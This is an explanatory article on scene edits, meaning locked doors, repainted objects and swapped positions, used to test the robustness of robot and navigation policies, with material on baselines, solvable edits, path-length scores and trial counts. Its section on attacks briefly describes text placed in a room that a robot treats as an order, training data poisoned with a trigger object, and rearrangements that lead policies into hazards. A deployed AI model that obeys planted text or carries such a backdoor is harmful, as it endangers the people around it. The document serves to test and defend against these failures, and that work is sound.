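# Adversarial scene edits as robustness tests for robots

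## Scene edits and the robots they test

A scene edit is a deliberate change to a robot's surroundings that leaves the robot, its sensors and its instruction unchanged. Researchers use such edits to test embodied agents, AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated space. A robot that does well in familiar rooms may perceive, plan and act competently, or it may repeat movements that happened to work during training. To distinguish between these explanations, testers change the room and watch what the robot does.

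Suppose a household robot reliably carries out the instruction "fetch the cup from the kitchen". A tester locks the kitchen door before one trial. Before another, she leaves the door open but changes the cup's colour and pattern. Before a third, she swaps the positions of the cup and a bowl.

Locking the door is an affordance edit, meaning that it changes which actions are possible for the robot. An affordance is an action that an object or place allows a given robot, such as opening a door or grasping a cup. The edit tests feasibility checks and replanning, because the robot has to detect that its usual route no longer works and find another, perhaps through the dining room.

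Repainting a cup may keep a robot from recognizing it, though the cup is in the same place and as easy to grasp as before. This is an appearance edit, as is adding a look-alike, such as a second cup of nearly the same shape.

Swapping the cup and the bowl is a layout edit, which changes where things stand. In a whole house, layout edits test localisation (working out where the robot and its target are) and route planning. On a single table, they test whether the arm goes to the cup or to the spot where the cup used to be. *APT* (2026) describes a swap of this kind in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. The objects trade starting positions and the instruction stays the same, so a policy that relies on usual positions reaches for the wrong thing. (A policy is the trained model that turns what the robot senses, and its instruction, into actions.)

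In one LIBERO task, the robot must put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which extends the same task set, reports that some high-scoring models moved toward the target's familiar position after the target had been moved, and went through the grasping motion even when no target was there. This behaviour suggests memorisation but does not prove it, and the paper does not claim that it does.

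The families overlap. Moving a sofa two metres is a layout edit, but if the sofa ends up across a doorway, it is an affordance edit too. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a generator that shifts exactly one object in an apartment to make navigation harder, and its method does not distinguish a longer route from a blocked one. Appearance edits can also affect the layout. In *RoboStressBench* (2026), a test of image-reading models, changes to lighting and surface material leave the layout alone, but an object inserted as clutter may alter it, so human annotators check each edited image and correct the labels that mark the target. It seems best to name an edit after the feature the tester meant to change, then check what else changed.

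### What the robots take in and put out

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows a written route description through a building by sight. The agent in *FutureNav* (2026) receives the instruction and every colour frame its camera has recorded so far, and it outputs one of four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The agent in *NavJev* (2026) gets twelve views in colour and depth at each step, which together cover the full circle around it. From these it builds a list of reachable waypoints, each with a direction and a distance, and it picks one or stops. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) treats route-following together with related tasks, including finding a named kind of object, exploring a building to answer a question about it, and flying a drone along a described route.

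The actions a robot can take limit what a scene edit can test. None of FutureNav's four actions opens a door, so closing a door and locking it both test only whether the agent finds a way around.

Language-model planners work a level above the policy. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large general-purpose models, treats the two as separate modules. The planner takes the instruction and the history of observations and produces a high-level plan, such as "go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, return". The policy turns the plan and the observations into an executable action, which further components turn into motor commands. The planner is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which also reads images.

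Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, is a current example. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it plans multi-step tasks and can call tools such as Google Search, while a separate model handles the motor work. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it also observes the room and tracks progress until the task is done. The locked kitchen door tests this monitoring, because the first step of the plan fails and every later step depends on it.

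The separate model that handles motor control is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from vision-language models by this output. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the VLA receives current camera frames, the instruction, and sometimes readings from the robot's joints at each step. The instruction stays the same throughout. The VLA then returns a list of numbers, such as joint velocities and a gripper command.

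Two design choices affect how a VLA responds to a changed scene. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build and deploy these systems, recommends predicting actions in chunks instead of one at a time. A robot that finishes a chunk before it uses a new image will respond late to a runtime edit, a scene edit made while the robot is carrying out its task. The survey also advises against using long image histories unless the task needs memory, partly because a policy can learn cues from them that do not cause the correct action. Scene edits can reveal whether a policy relies on such cues.

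These types of system overlap. FutureNav builds its navigator around what its paper calls a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and Gong and colleagues treat VLAs as covering both planning and policy.

### Scene edits and other attacks

A robot can go wrong because of tampering that has nothing to do with the room. A compact formula, adapted from the notation of Gong and colleagues, keeps the cases apart:

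*a* = π(*P*(*s*), *u*)

Here *s* is the true state of the surroundings, *P* is the perception that turns this state into observations, *u* is the user's instruction, π is the trained policy and *a* is the resulting action. A scene edit directly changes only *s*, and the camera then records the changed room accurately.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 recorded attacks by where the attacker first gets in. Most tampering fits clearly into one of its twelve entry points.

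| Change | Part of the formula | Entry point in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Altered camera pixels | The output of *P* | Perception and sensors |
| Altered instruction | *u* | User instruction |
| Poisoned training data | π | Model, data and supply chain |
| Written command placed in the room | *s*, but it works like *u* | Physical semantic environment |
| Scene edit | *s* | Depends on the edit |

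Written commands fit awkwardly among scene edits. A note on the refrigerator reading "stop and go back" physically changes the kitchen, and the robot reads it correctly, but its model fails by treating the note as an order. Liu and colleagues describe this as a problem of authority and propose tracking where a piece of text came from and what it may change. Such a rule would not help a robot that fails to recognise a repainted cup, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds of test separate.

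An attack that poisons training data can also look like a scene edit. An attacker may use the poisoned data to train a policy to misbehave whenever a certain object is in view, then later put that object on the table. Liu and colleagues assign this attack to the training stage, where the harm began. A scene edit tests a policy that nobody has tampered with.

The three kitchen edits are harder to place in their scheme. It puts three-dimensional textures and printed patches under perception, so the repainted cup would probably go there, although nothing is wrong with the camera. The locked door and the swapped cup don't clearly fit anywhere. One entry point covers "affordances" and "object relations", but it is defined in terms of a forged record inside the robot's software, and locking a door doesn't forge a record.

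Other surveys from 2026 categorize attacks differently. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a category for scene edits. They separate attacks that alter the physical world, "through adversarial patches, object rearrangement, or geometric deformation", from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), poisoning and attacks on the match between images and language. They note that physical attacks can keep working after a software update, since the attacker never touched the software. Yet they go on to describe text in the scene, deformed objects and camouflaged patches, and say hardly anything about moving furniture.

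Gong and colleagues divide "visual manipulation" into two groups, one for patches and textures and one for changes to real objects or scenes. But their two leading examples of scene manipulation rely on text that the robot reads as an instruction. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 500 papers by the capability under attack: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and the memory and tool use of more autonomous agents. The repainted cup would fall under perception and the locked door under planning. These categories fit what each edit tests, but planning also includes jailbreaks. A reader who wants to know how robots respond to a rearranged room will have to look under several headings, and a count of "environmental attacks" may not measure this.

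### Attackers, ordinary change and the average score

Testers edit scenes for two purposes. One is to model an attacker who can enter the room. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines an attacker who may look at the scene and rearrange its objects before the robot starts, but may not change the instruction, access the model, interfere with the sensors or bring in anything new. Of the three kitchen edits, only the swap is allowed under these rules.

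The other purpose is to find weaknesses that ordinary life would also expose, since people in homes, hospitals and warehouses move things all day without meaning any harm. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) presented attacks both as a security threat and as a way to understand agents and make them sturdier. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from laser-based distance sensing in which an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection cause the same perceptual failure. The two situations expose the same weakness in the robot and differ in how often they occur.

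A high average score can hide a weakness that matters with or without an attacker. Suppose a kitchen has 100 equally likely arrangements, and the robot always fails in the two where the cup stands behind the bowl but succeeds in the rest. Its average success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the task, is 98%. An attacker who has seen it fail can choose one of those two arrangements every time and bring the rate to zero. Without an attacker, a household that wants one cup a day can expect about seven failures a year, all from the same cause. A tester who draws 50 arrangements at random has a 36% chance of missing the problem (0.98 to the power of 50).

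The five action policies in the EnvTrap study succeeded in 80.0% to 95.7% of trials in safe layouts, but the researchers could still produce hazardous outcomes at high rates by rearranging the objects. The policies would have passed a benchmark made up only of the safe layouts, despite these hazards.

An average over many kinds of change can hide large differences between them. The policy OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of the ordinary tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* and averages 58.9% over 22 changes made before the robot starts. It scores 94.6% when the instruction is reworded, 82.0% on a group of environment changes that includes partly hidden objects, 44.1% on a group that includes moved objects and obstructed paths, and 0.0% on a change to how its actions are executed. Rankings can also shift. FastWAM beats π0.5 on the ordinary tasks, 97.8% to 93.3%, but falls behind it, 70.1% to 73.8%, when changes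 occur during the task.

Two of LIBERO-PRO's four types of change are scene edits, which give objects a new appearance or new positions. The other two change the wording of the instruction or the goal itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 200 trials for each type in each group of tasks and reports the four results alongside their mean, because the separate results show what a policy is good at. The separate results in *Grounded Action Model* (2026) show differences that a mean would hide. The policies it used for comparison did well under new appearances and new wording but collapsed under new positions and new goals. The paper's own model, which takes its target from a click or a drawn box, did worse than those policies on appearance, with success rates of 0.69 and 0.50 in two of the four groups.

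Instead of averaging over edits, a tester can run a worst-case search, choosing edits by how badly the robot does on them. If *S*(*e*) is the success rate after edit *e*, a random test estimates the mean of *S*(*e*), while a worst-case search looks for the edit that minimizes it. *SADA* (2018) gave an early general form of the method for agents in simulated environments, including self-driving agents. A program called the adversary sets the features of the environment, the agent runs an episode, and the adversary uses the agent's score to pick harder settings for the next one.

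A worst-case result does not show how often the bad arrangement would occur by chance, so it cannot replace the average for someone who wants to know how a robot will do on a normal day. The search may also miss a worse arrangement, so the lowest score it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The result also depends heavily on which edits the tester allows. If she may take the cup out of the house, every robot scores zero and she learns nothing, so she has to limit the search to solvable edits, which leave the robot some way to complete its task.

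## Setting up a fair test

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials before a scene edit and 60% afterwards. The edit may have exposed a weakness, but the drop could also come from a software update between the two rounds, harder starting points in the second round, an edit that made some trials impossible for any robot, or chance. To rule these out, the tester keeps the robot, its instruction and the rule for success the same, and records a baseline. She decides what she may edit and by how much, proves that the task is still possible, and adds a control edit for comparison. Then she chooses her measures and the number of trials.

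In a small example house, the robot starts in the hall with the instruction "go to the kitchen". It can go through the living room, which is 4 m from the hall and 3 m from the kitchen, or through the bedroom, which is 5 m from the hall and 6 m from the kitchen. These distances are between marked spots, one in each room, and the living-room spot is right beside the door to the kitchen. The shortest route is 7 m, but it becomes 11 m if the tester locks that door.

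### The robot and the rule for success

A fair test uses the same machine and the same settings in both rounds. *Physical AI* warns that a different control rate (how often the robot issues commands) or a different history of observations changes the system under test. If either changes between rounds, the tester can't tell whether that change or the lock caused the failures.

The tester also has to control what the robot knows about the house before each trial. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents the recommendations of a working group on navigation research, including that researchers measure and report an agent's exposure to the test building before the trial. This exposure changes what a locked door tests, because a robot that has already mapped the house has to notice that its map is out of date, while one that is new to the house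 only has to explore. If the robot keeps its memory between trials, it may find the locked door once and take the bedroom route every time after that.

The success rule needs similar care. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent signal explicitly when it has finished, and that testers judge its position at that moment. Otherwise, a robot sent to the kitchen would pass if it wandered through without recognising the room. They suggest counting the robot as successful if it is within twice its body width of the goal. The usual threshold in vision-and-language navigation is much looser, at 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

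The survey also defines an "oracle" success rate, which counts a trial as successful if the agent comes within the threshold distance of the goal at any point, measured in a straight line. With a 3 m threshold, a robot standing at the locked door in the example house would get credit for reaching the kitchen, because it is no more than 3 m from the kitchen spot, although it still has 15 m to walk. The survey treats a large gap between oracle and ordinary success as a sign that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop, but that diagnosis would be wrong here because the robot never entered the kitchen. Anderson and colleagues recommend using the shortest walking distance instead, which takes walls into account. The tester has to recompute it after the edit, since on the old map the door is still 3 m from the goal.

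### The baseline and the limits of the edit

The baseline is the robot's result in the unedited house, under the same rules. Without it, the tester may blame an edit, such as a lock, for failures that would have happened anyway. A low baseline can also make a robot look more robust than it is.

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated navigation agents with degraded camera images and faulty movement. Most of these changes affect the robot rather than the room, so they are not scene edits, but the results show how different baselines complicate comparisons. Simulated dirt and water on the lens cut the success rate of an agent travelling to given coordinates from 99% to 34%, a fall of 65 points. The success rate of an agent looking for a named kind of object fell by only 24 points, from 31% to 7%, yet this agent lost a larger share of its successes (78%, compared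 with 66%). Reporting the success rates with and without the change is therefore safer than reporting only the difference.

Before any trial with an edit, the tester writes down what she may change. In the house, the rule might be that she may lock one inside door before the robot starts and change nothing else. Without a limit, she can keep changing the house until the robot fails, and the result will depend on her persistence as much as on the robot.

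It also helps to state the limit in physical units, such as centimetres moved or objects added, because labels like "mild" and "severe" can mislead. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for vision-language-action models, gives its changes three levels of severity. As the camera shift grew, the success rate of one version of the GR00T N1.7 model fell as expected, from 63% to 46% to 29%. With distracting objects, however, its success rate rose from 72% to 78.5% to 81.5% as the nominal severity increased.

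### Solvable and impossible edits

A fair test needs a solvable task, because failing an impossible one does not show that a robot is bad at reaching the goal. For navigation, the tester can prove that a task is solvable by running a shortest-path search on the edited map. In the example house, the search finds the 11 m route through the bedroom. Anderson and colleagues used such a search to check every pair of start and goal positions in their standard scenarios. On a map made of linked viewpoints, such as the one used by the navigation benchmark R2R-UNO, the same check identifies route segments that the tester can remove without cutting off the goal. For object handling, the tester also has to check reach and collisions, as the validity rules of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* require.

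If the tester also locks the door between the bedroom and the kitchen, the search finds no route and the task is impossible. She can still run a useful test, but it now tests whether the robot reports failure correctly, and it needs its own success rule. The robot should stop within a time limit and report that it can't reach the kitchen. FutureNav's agent can't make that report, because its only way to end a trial is to stop, and stopping also means that it has arrived.

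A correct report may still be a guess. If the robot can detect a lock only by trying the door, it has to walk 4 m to the first door, 4 m back and 5 m to the second, 13 m in all, before it can know that both are locked. A robot that reports failure after 4 m has tried only the first door. The tester can catch such guesses by including trials with only the living-room door locked, where the same report would be false. Without those trials, a robot that always gives up would get a perfect score.

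Whether a task is still solvable after an edit also depends on the robot. A sofa that leaves a 50 cm gap in a doorway blocks a 65 cm wide robot but lets a 40 cm wide one through. The tester therefore has to repeat the check for each robot, which takes a lot of work if the task involves opening cupboards and picking things up.

### Checking what a scene permits

Maillard, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *SceneTeract*, automate much of this work. Their program takes a three-dimensional scene, a task in words and a profile of the agent. The profile covers the width the agent needs to pass, its eye and shoulder height, its reach, and whether it walks or rolls. A vision-language model breaks the task into simple actions, such as "go to the cabinet" and "open the cabinet". Geometric tools then apply between one and four of the following five checks to each action, depending on its kind:

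- **Navigation:** The program removes obstacles from the floor plan and shrinks the free space to allow for the agent's width. The place where the agent must stand has to connect to the place where it is now.
- **Reach:** Some part of the object must be within arm's length of a spot the agent can get to, either upright or crouching.
- **Interaction:** The part that the agent must use, such as a handle, has to be within reach too. Image models locate this part.
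- **Clearance:** A box-shaped space in front of the object must be free, so that a door or drawer has room to open.
- **Visibility:** The program draws lines from the agent's eyes to the centre and corners of the object, and more than 15% of them must be unobstructed.

Opening a cabinet requires the first four checks, in that order. Going somewhere requires only the navigation check, and looking at something requires only the visibility check. If any action fails, the whole task counts as impossible, and the program reports which check failed.

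Maillard and colleagues applied the program to 1,132 synthetic living and dining rooms, with one everyday task per room and three human profiles. The task was possible in 59.0% of rooms for an adult, 66.0% for a child and 42.5% for a wheelchair user. The child did better than the adult on navigation, needing a passage of only 30 cm rather than 40 cm. Nobody had edited these rooms to make them difficult. If a tester gave a robot the adult's dimensions, about four in ten tasks would be impossible before she edited anything.

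The checks can be wrong. In a review of 100 complete results, human judgments matched the program's on 91.0% of final outcomes and 96.3% of 454 individual steps. The program treats the scene as static and tests only geometry. A tester would therefore have to represent a locked door as a wall, and a cup too heavy to lift would pass. If a person can complete the task by steering the robot, that is stronger evidence than a passed check that the robot's body can do it.

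A quicker check would be to show a vision-language model the room and ask whether the task is possible. Maillard and colleagues compared models' answers with their program's results on 681 tasks in 227 rooms. They asked each model about the whole task, then about each action separately. In the second case, they counted a task as possible only if the model accepted every action. When asked about whole tasks, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, judged every one possible and was right 59.8% of the time. The most accurate model on whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right only 62.8% of the time.

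Accuracy hides the two kinds of error, which matter differently to a tester. The published figures give these error rates:

| Model | Impossible tasks judged possible, whole task | Same, action by action | Possible tasks judged impossible, whole task | Same, action by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 15% | 27% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 51% | 26% | 29% |
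| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 97% | 0% | 2% |

Breaking the task into actions helped Gemini 3 Flash most, raising its accuracy from 62.1% to 69.9%. Its agreement with the program may somewhat overstate its ability, because the program also uses Gemini 3 Flash to plan the actions and choose where the agent should stand. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted few impossible tasks but rejected more than half of the possible ones, so a tester who relied on it would end up with a small set of tasks, probably the easier ones. These models date from March 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a tester would need to check their judgments against geometry or real runs before relying on them.

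### Control edits

Even a solvable edit changes more than one thing. Locking a door that was open also means closing it and perhaps adding a new lock, so a robot may fail because the doorway looks unfamiliar rather than because the door is locked. To help separate these causes, the tester can run a control edit that is similar in size and visibility but leaves out the feature under test. If the robot can push doors open, the tester can fit the same lock to the same closed door and leave it unlocked. If it can't, the tester can lean a spare door against the wall beside the open doorway, though this matches the locked door less closely.

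Suppose the robot succeeds in 54 of 60 trials at baseline, 51 of 60 with the control edit and 36 of 60 with the door locked. Locking the door lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points. The control edit lowers it by 5, so the loss of the route accounts for about 25. If the robot had succeeded in only 37 of the 60 control trials, the look of the door would have caused nearly all of the drop, and work on route planning would probably have been wasted.

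A good control can clearly show what caused a failure. In the EnvTrap study, Liu and colleagues rearranged the same objects with and without a dangerous relation between them. The action policies caused hazards in 78.6% to 92.9% of the dangerous scenes but in at most 1.4% of the controls.

### Measuring the detour

The success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that goes straight to the bedroom route from one that circles the house for ten minutes first. Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that does, success weighted by path length (SPL):

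SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trials. For trial *i*, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. A failed trial scores 0, and a success by the shortest route scores 1. A robot that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Testers therefore need to report the success rate alongside SPL.

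Suppose the robot in the house with one locked door walks 4 m to the living room, tries the door, walks 4 m back to the hall and then takes the 11 m route through the bedroom to the kitchen. It has walked 19 m, so it scores 11/19, or 0.58, against the 11 m route. If the tester forgets to update the shortest route from 7 m to 11 m, the robot scores 7/19, or 0.37. The lower score is unfair because no robot could have reached the kitchen in 7 m with the door locked. Even a robot that went straight through the bedroom would score only 0.64 against the old route.

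The score of 0.58 is still too harsh. The 11 m route is the shortest only if the robot already knows that the door is locked, and it could not know this until it tried the door. Trying it was also sensible. If the door is locked with probability *q*, a robot that tries it first walks 7 + 12*q* metres on average, and one that always takes the bedroom route walks 11 m, so trying the door first is shorter on average whenever *q* is below one third. Yet the robot that never tries the door scores a perfect 1.00 in the edited house. It scores lower than the other robot only in the unedited house, by 0.64 to 1.00.

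One remedy is to report a second ratio, based on the best route for a robot that doesn't know about the lock. That route is 19 m for a robot that tries the living-room door first, so the robot in the example scores 1.00. A robot that wanders a further 5 m would score 0.79 on this ratio and 0.46 on ordinary SPL. The tester has to state what she assumes the robot could have known. If a red light on the lock is visible from the hall, the robot could have avoided the 8 m trip to the door and back.

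SPL has other faults that matter when an edit lengthens the route. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) advises against comparing SPL across sets of trials with very different shortest routes, because long routes leave more room for wasted movement. In the house, one wasted metre lowers the score to 0.88 on the 7 m route but only to 0.92 on the 11 m route. SPL also ignores time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL does not penalise pausing or turning on the spot. A robot that spins at the locked door for two minutes before turning back would still score 0.58.

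The tester can cover these gaps by recording the time taken, the number of attempts at the door and any collisions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting several measures beside the success rate and describing how the robot failed. A robot that keeps pushing the locked door until time runs out needs a different fix from one that turns back and gets lost in the bedroom.

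### How many trials, and from which starting points

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it may be. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For a measured success rate *p* in *n* independent trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives its two ends as:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

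For a 95% interval, *z* is about 1.96. With 54 successes in 60 trials before the edit, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. With 36 successes in 60 trials after it, the interval runs from about 47% to 71%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With only ten trials in each condition, the same two rates would give intervals of 60–98% and 31–83%, and the tester could conclude very little.

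The number of trials a tester needs depends on the size of the drop in success rate they want to detect. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The same calculation gives only about 32 trials per condition for a drop from 90% to 60%. To report a single success rate to within ten percentage points, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, both give a figure of about 100 trials.

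Pooling results from many tasks narrows the confidence interval for the average but not for any one task. The LIBERO-PRO tests in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* use 20 trials on each of ten tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the pooled result and about 20 for a single task.

Trials on a real robot are slow, but testers can reduce the number they need. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a sequential test, which lets the tester check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The test accepts graded scores as well as success and failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials with graded scores established a difference that would have taken 80 trials with success and failure alone. The stopping rule has to be set before the trials begin, because a tester who stops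 whenever the gap looks convincing will find many differences that don't exist.

She can also get more from each trial by using the same starting states before and after the edit. Some starts are harder than others because the robot may face a wall or stand where a cabinet hides the doorway. If the second round happens to include more hard starts, the success rate falls even if the lock has no effect. Anderson and colleagues avoided this in one set of scenarios by combining five starting points, five targets and five arrangements of the objects, so that they tested every arrangement with the same starts and targets.

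Matched starts also make smaller effects detectable. Suppose the robot succeeds from 54 of 60 starts before the edit and from 48 after it. Treated as two separate samples, these results are compatible with no change. If the starts match, the tester can compare them one by one and might find that six changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If the edit made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so running the baseline twice helps show how often a start's result changes without an edit.

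Matching the starting conditions is easy in simulation, where a fixed random seed can reproduce them. It takes longer on real robots, where positions have to be marked on the floor. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for example, used fixed seeds to set the starting conditions in simulation, but had a human operator reset and randomise the real scene before each trial.

All these calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. That isn't true in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of industrial tasks in which the robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. Counting every job as an independent trial would make the result look more certain than it is, so the paper recommends counting each whole run as one trial or correcting for the dependence between jobs.

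The choice of unit also limits how far the result generalizes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that when claiming a robot can handle unseen objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of trials. Similarly, 60 trials at one locked door measure how the robot copes with that door. To find out how it copes with locked doors in general, the tester needs more doors and more houses.

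## Locked doors, blocked routes and unusable objects

An affordance edit removes an action that the robot would otherwise use. A tester can delete a connection from a map so that the robot can no longer move directly between two places, block its way with an obstacle in a real or simulated room, or change an object's state by locking, occupying, dirtying, breaking or removing it.

Deleting a connection is quick, and the tester can check exactly whether another route exists. But the robot doesn't have to steer around anything, so the edit tests little more than route choice. Blocking a doorway with a sofa also tests perception and steering. Changing an object's state may not alter the room's geometry. A locked door can look just like an unlocked one, and a shortest-path search can't detect that a microwave is broken.

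The tester also has to work out when the robot could first know about the edit. Four edits to the example house show how much this varies:

| Edit | When the robot can first know |
|---|---|
| A lock on the living-room door, announced in a message | Before it sets off |
| A sofa across the doorway | When the doorway comes into view |
| A lock on a closed door, with no message | When it tries the door |
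| A microwave that runs but no longer heats | When it checks the food |

No action fails when the microwave is broken. The robot can still put the soup in, press start, take the soup out and serve it cold.

Running the same edit with and without a message about it helps to locate a fault. If the robot takes the bedroom route when it gets a message about the lock, but gets stuck when it has to discover the lock itself, it can plan the detour but has trouble noticing or remembering the problem. *UrbanGround* (2026), a navigation benchmark set in a real-scale city, closes a pedestrian segment after the agent has set off, announces the closure once and keeps it marked on the map. The agent doesn't have to detect the closure, so a failure suggests a problem with its replanning or navigation.

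### Blocking routes on a map

An early test of blocked routes, R2R-UNO, combines deleted connections with painted obstacles. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, built it from R2R, a standard set of vision-and-language navigation tasks. R2R uses panoramic photographs from fixed viewpoints in 90 buildings, with links between neighbouring viewpoints. The agent moves from one viewpoint to a linked one until it decides to stop, and the usual 3 m threshold for success applies. The researchers edited the routes in four steps:

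1. **Find removable segments.** For each route, they looked for links whose removal would still leave some other path between the two ends.
2. **Block one, two or three of them.** They removed these links singly and in combinations, checking each combination for a remaining path. The new reference route takes the shortest detour around each block and then rejoins the described route. They dropped reference routes of more than 15, 20 or 25 viewpoints, depending on the number of blocks.
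3. **Paint an obstacle into the views.** An image generator added an object, such as a suitcase, a sofa or a dog, to the strip of floor leading to the next viewpoint. The researchers did this for the views from both ends of the link and copied the object into overlapping views.
4. **Filter out bad images.** The generator sometimes failed to produce the object, especially if similar furniture stood nearby. The researchers therefore made candidates with ten kinds of object and scored each with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The scores for each kind tended to form two clusters, one for successes and one for failures, and they chose at random from the candidates in the better cluster. If there were none, they chose from the three highest scorers.

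Nearly all the original routes (98.8%) produced at least one edited version. The average route grew from 6.0 viewpoints to 8.2 with one block, 9.7 with two and 11.1 with three.

Hong and colleagues then tested agents that had trained only on open routes. In buildings that the agents had not seen before, two of them had these success rates and average walking distances:

| Agent | Open route | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
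|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 72%, 16.7 m | 44%, 19.0 m | 31%, 21.0 m | 23%, 22.2 m |
| HAMT | 65%, 15.2 m | 34%, 23.1 m | 22%, 28.0 m | 16%, 31.3 m |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the agents follow instructions rigidly and can't adapt when the route changes. That is probably right, but the drop has other possible causes. Longer routes give an agent more chances to go wrong, even without an obstacle. The 5,798 original routes also became 22,982 routes with a single block, so a route with many removable links counts several times. And the main comparison has no control edit, such as a suitcase painted beside a link that stays open, so some failures may come from the altered images. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fall of 28 percentage points after one block, but they make the exact effect of losing the link uncertain.

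When an R2R-UNO agent reaches one end of the blocked link, the next viewpoint is missing from its list of choices, and the painted object is the only sign of why. The agent can't walk into the obstacle and get a failure message. The painted object helps agents that have learned to use it. After retraining on blocked routes, DUET succeeded on 60.5% of single-block routes when the researchers only deleted the link, and on 68.5% when they also painted a filtered obstacle. For HAMT, the figures were 46.7% and 51.7%.

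### Why a map helps

DUET keeps a map of the viewpoints it has observed and can pick any of them as its next destination. HAMT stores its past observations as a sequence and chooses only among neighbouring viewpoints. In the example house, an agent like DUET that finds the living-room door locked can select the bedroom door it saw from the hall in one decision. An agent like HAMT has to choose to turn back, then choose a series of steps that the instruction doesn't mention. The walking distances fit this explanation. With three blocks, HAMT walked 9 m further than DUET on average and still reached the goal less often.

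Yet DUET's lead over HAMT hardly changed when the researchers blocked routes. It was 7 percentage points on open routes, 10 with one block, 9 with two and 7 with three. Only after both agents had trained on a mixture of open and blocked routes did the lead on three-block routes grow to 25 points, with DUET succeeding on 60% and HAMT on 35%. A map seems to make a detour easier to carry out, but the agent still has to learn when to take one. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the map may not account for all of DUET's lead.

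A robot also can't plan a detour through a door that is missing from its map. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models on exploring simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools, checking for people and choosing a safe gathering place. The eight models with downloadable weights left rooms unvisited in 95% of episodes. The three closed models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, explored more, though two of them stopped too early when they had an external notepad for their map. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for the Claude and GPT models and set it low for Gemini, so these results may understate what those models can do. The study tested exploration rather than detours, but an agent that stops exploring this early could easily miss the only other way into the kitchen.

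### Doors and obstacles in continuous space

A robot that moves freely can misjudge a gap, get stuck or wait for an obstacle to move, none of which can happen on a map of linked viewpoints. *Self-Evolutionary Replanning for Failure-Aware Motion Planning* (2026) tested a car-like robot leaving an office through a doorway with obstacles around it. The tests used three arrangements of the obstacles, each with the door open and with it almost closed. One version of the robot could revise its planner's settings after a failure, and the other could not. Both got through the open door in all three arrangements. With the door almost closed, the version that could revise its settings got through all three times, and the other never did. In one run, the robot got stuck in front of the gap after 8.6 seconds, changed its settings and passed through at 10.3 seconds.

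The open door is the baseline, and the successful runs prove that the edit was solvable. They also show that the planner's settings were at fault, since the same robot fitted through the same gap once those settings were changed. But three arrangements are too few to rule out chance. If the two versions were equally good and chance decided which did better in each arrangement, the same version would do better in all three 25% of the time.

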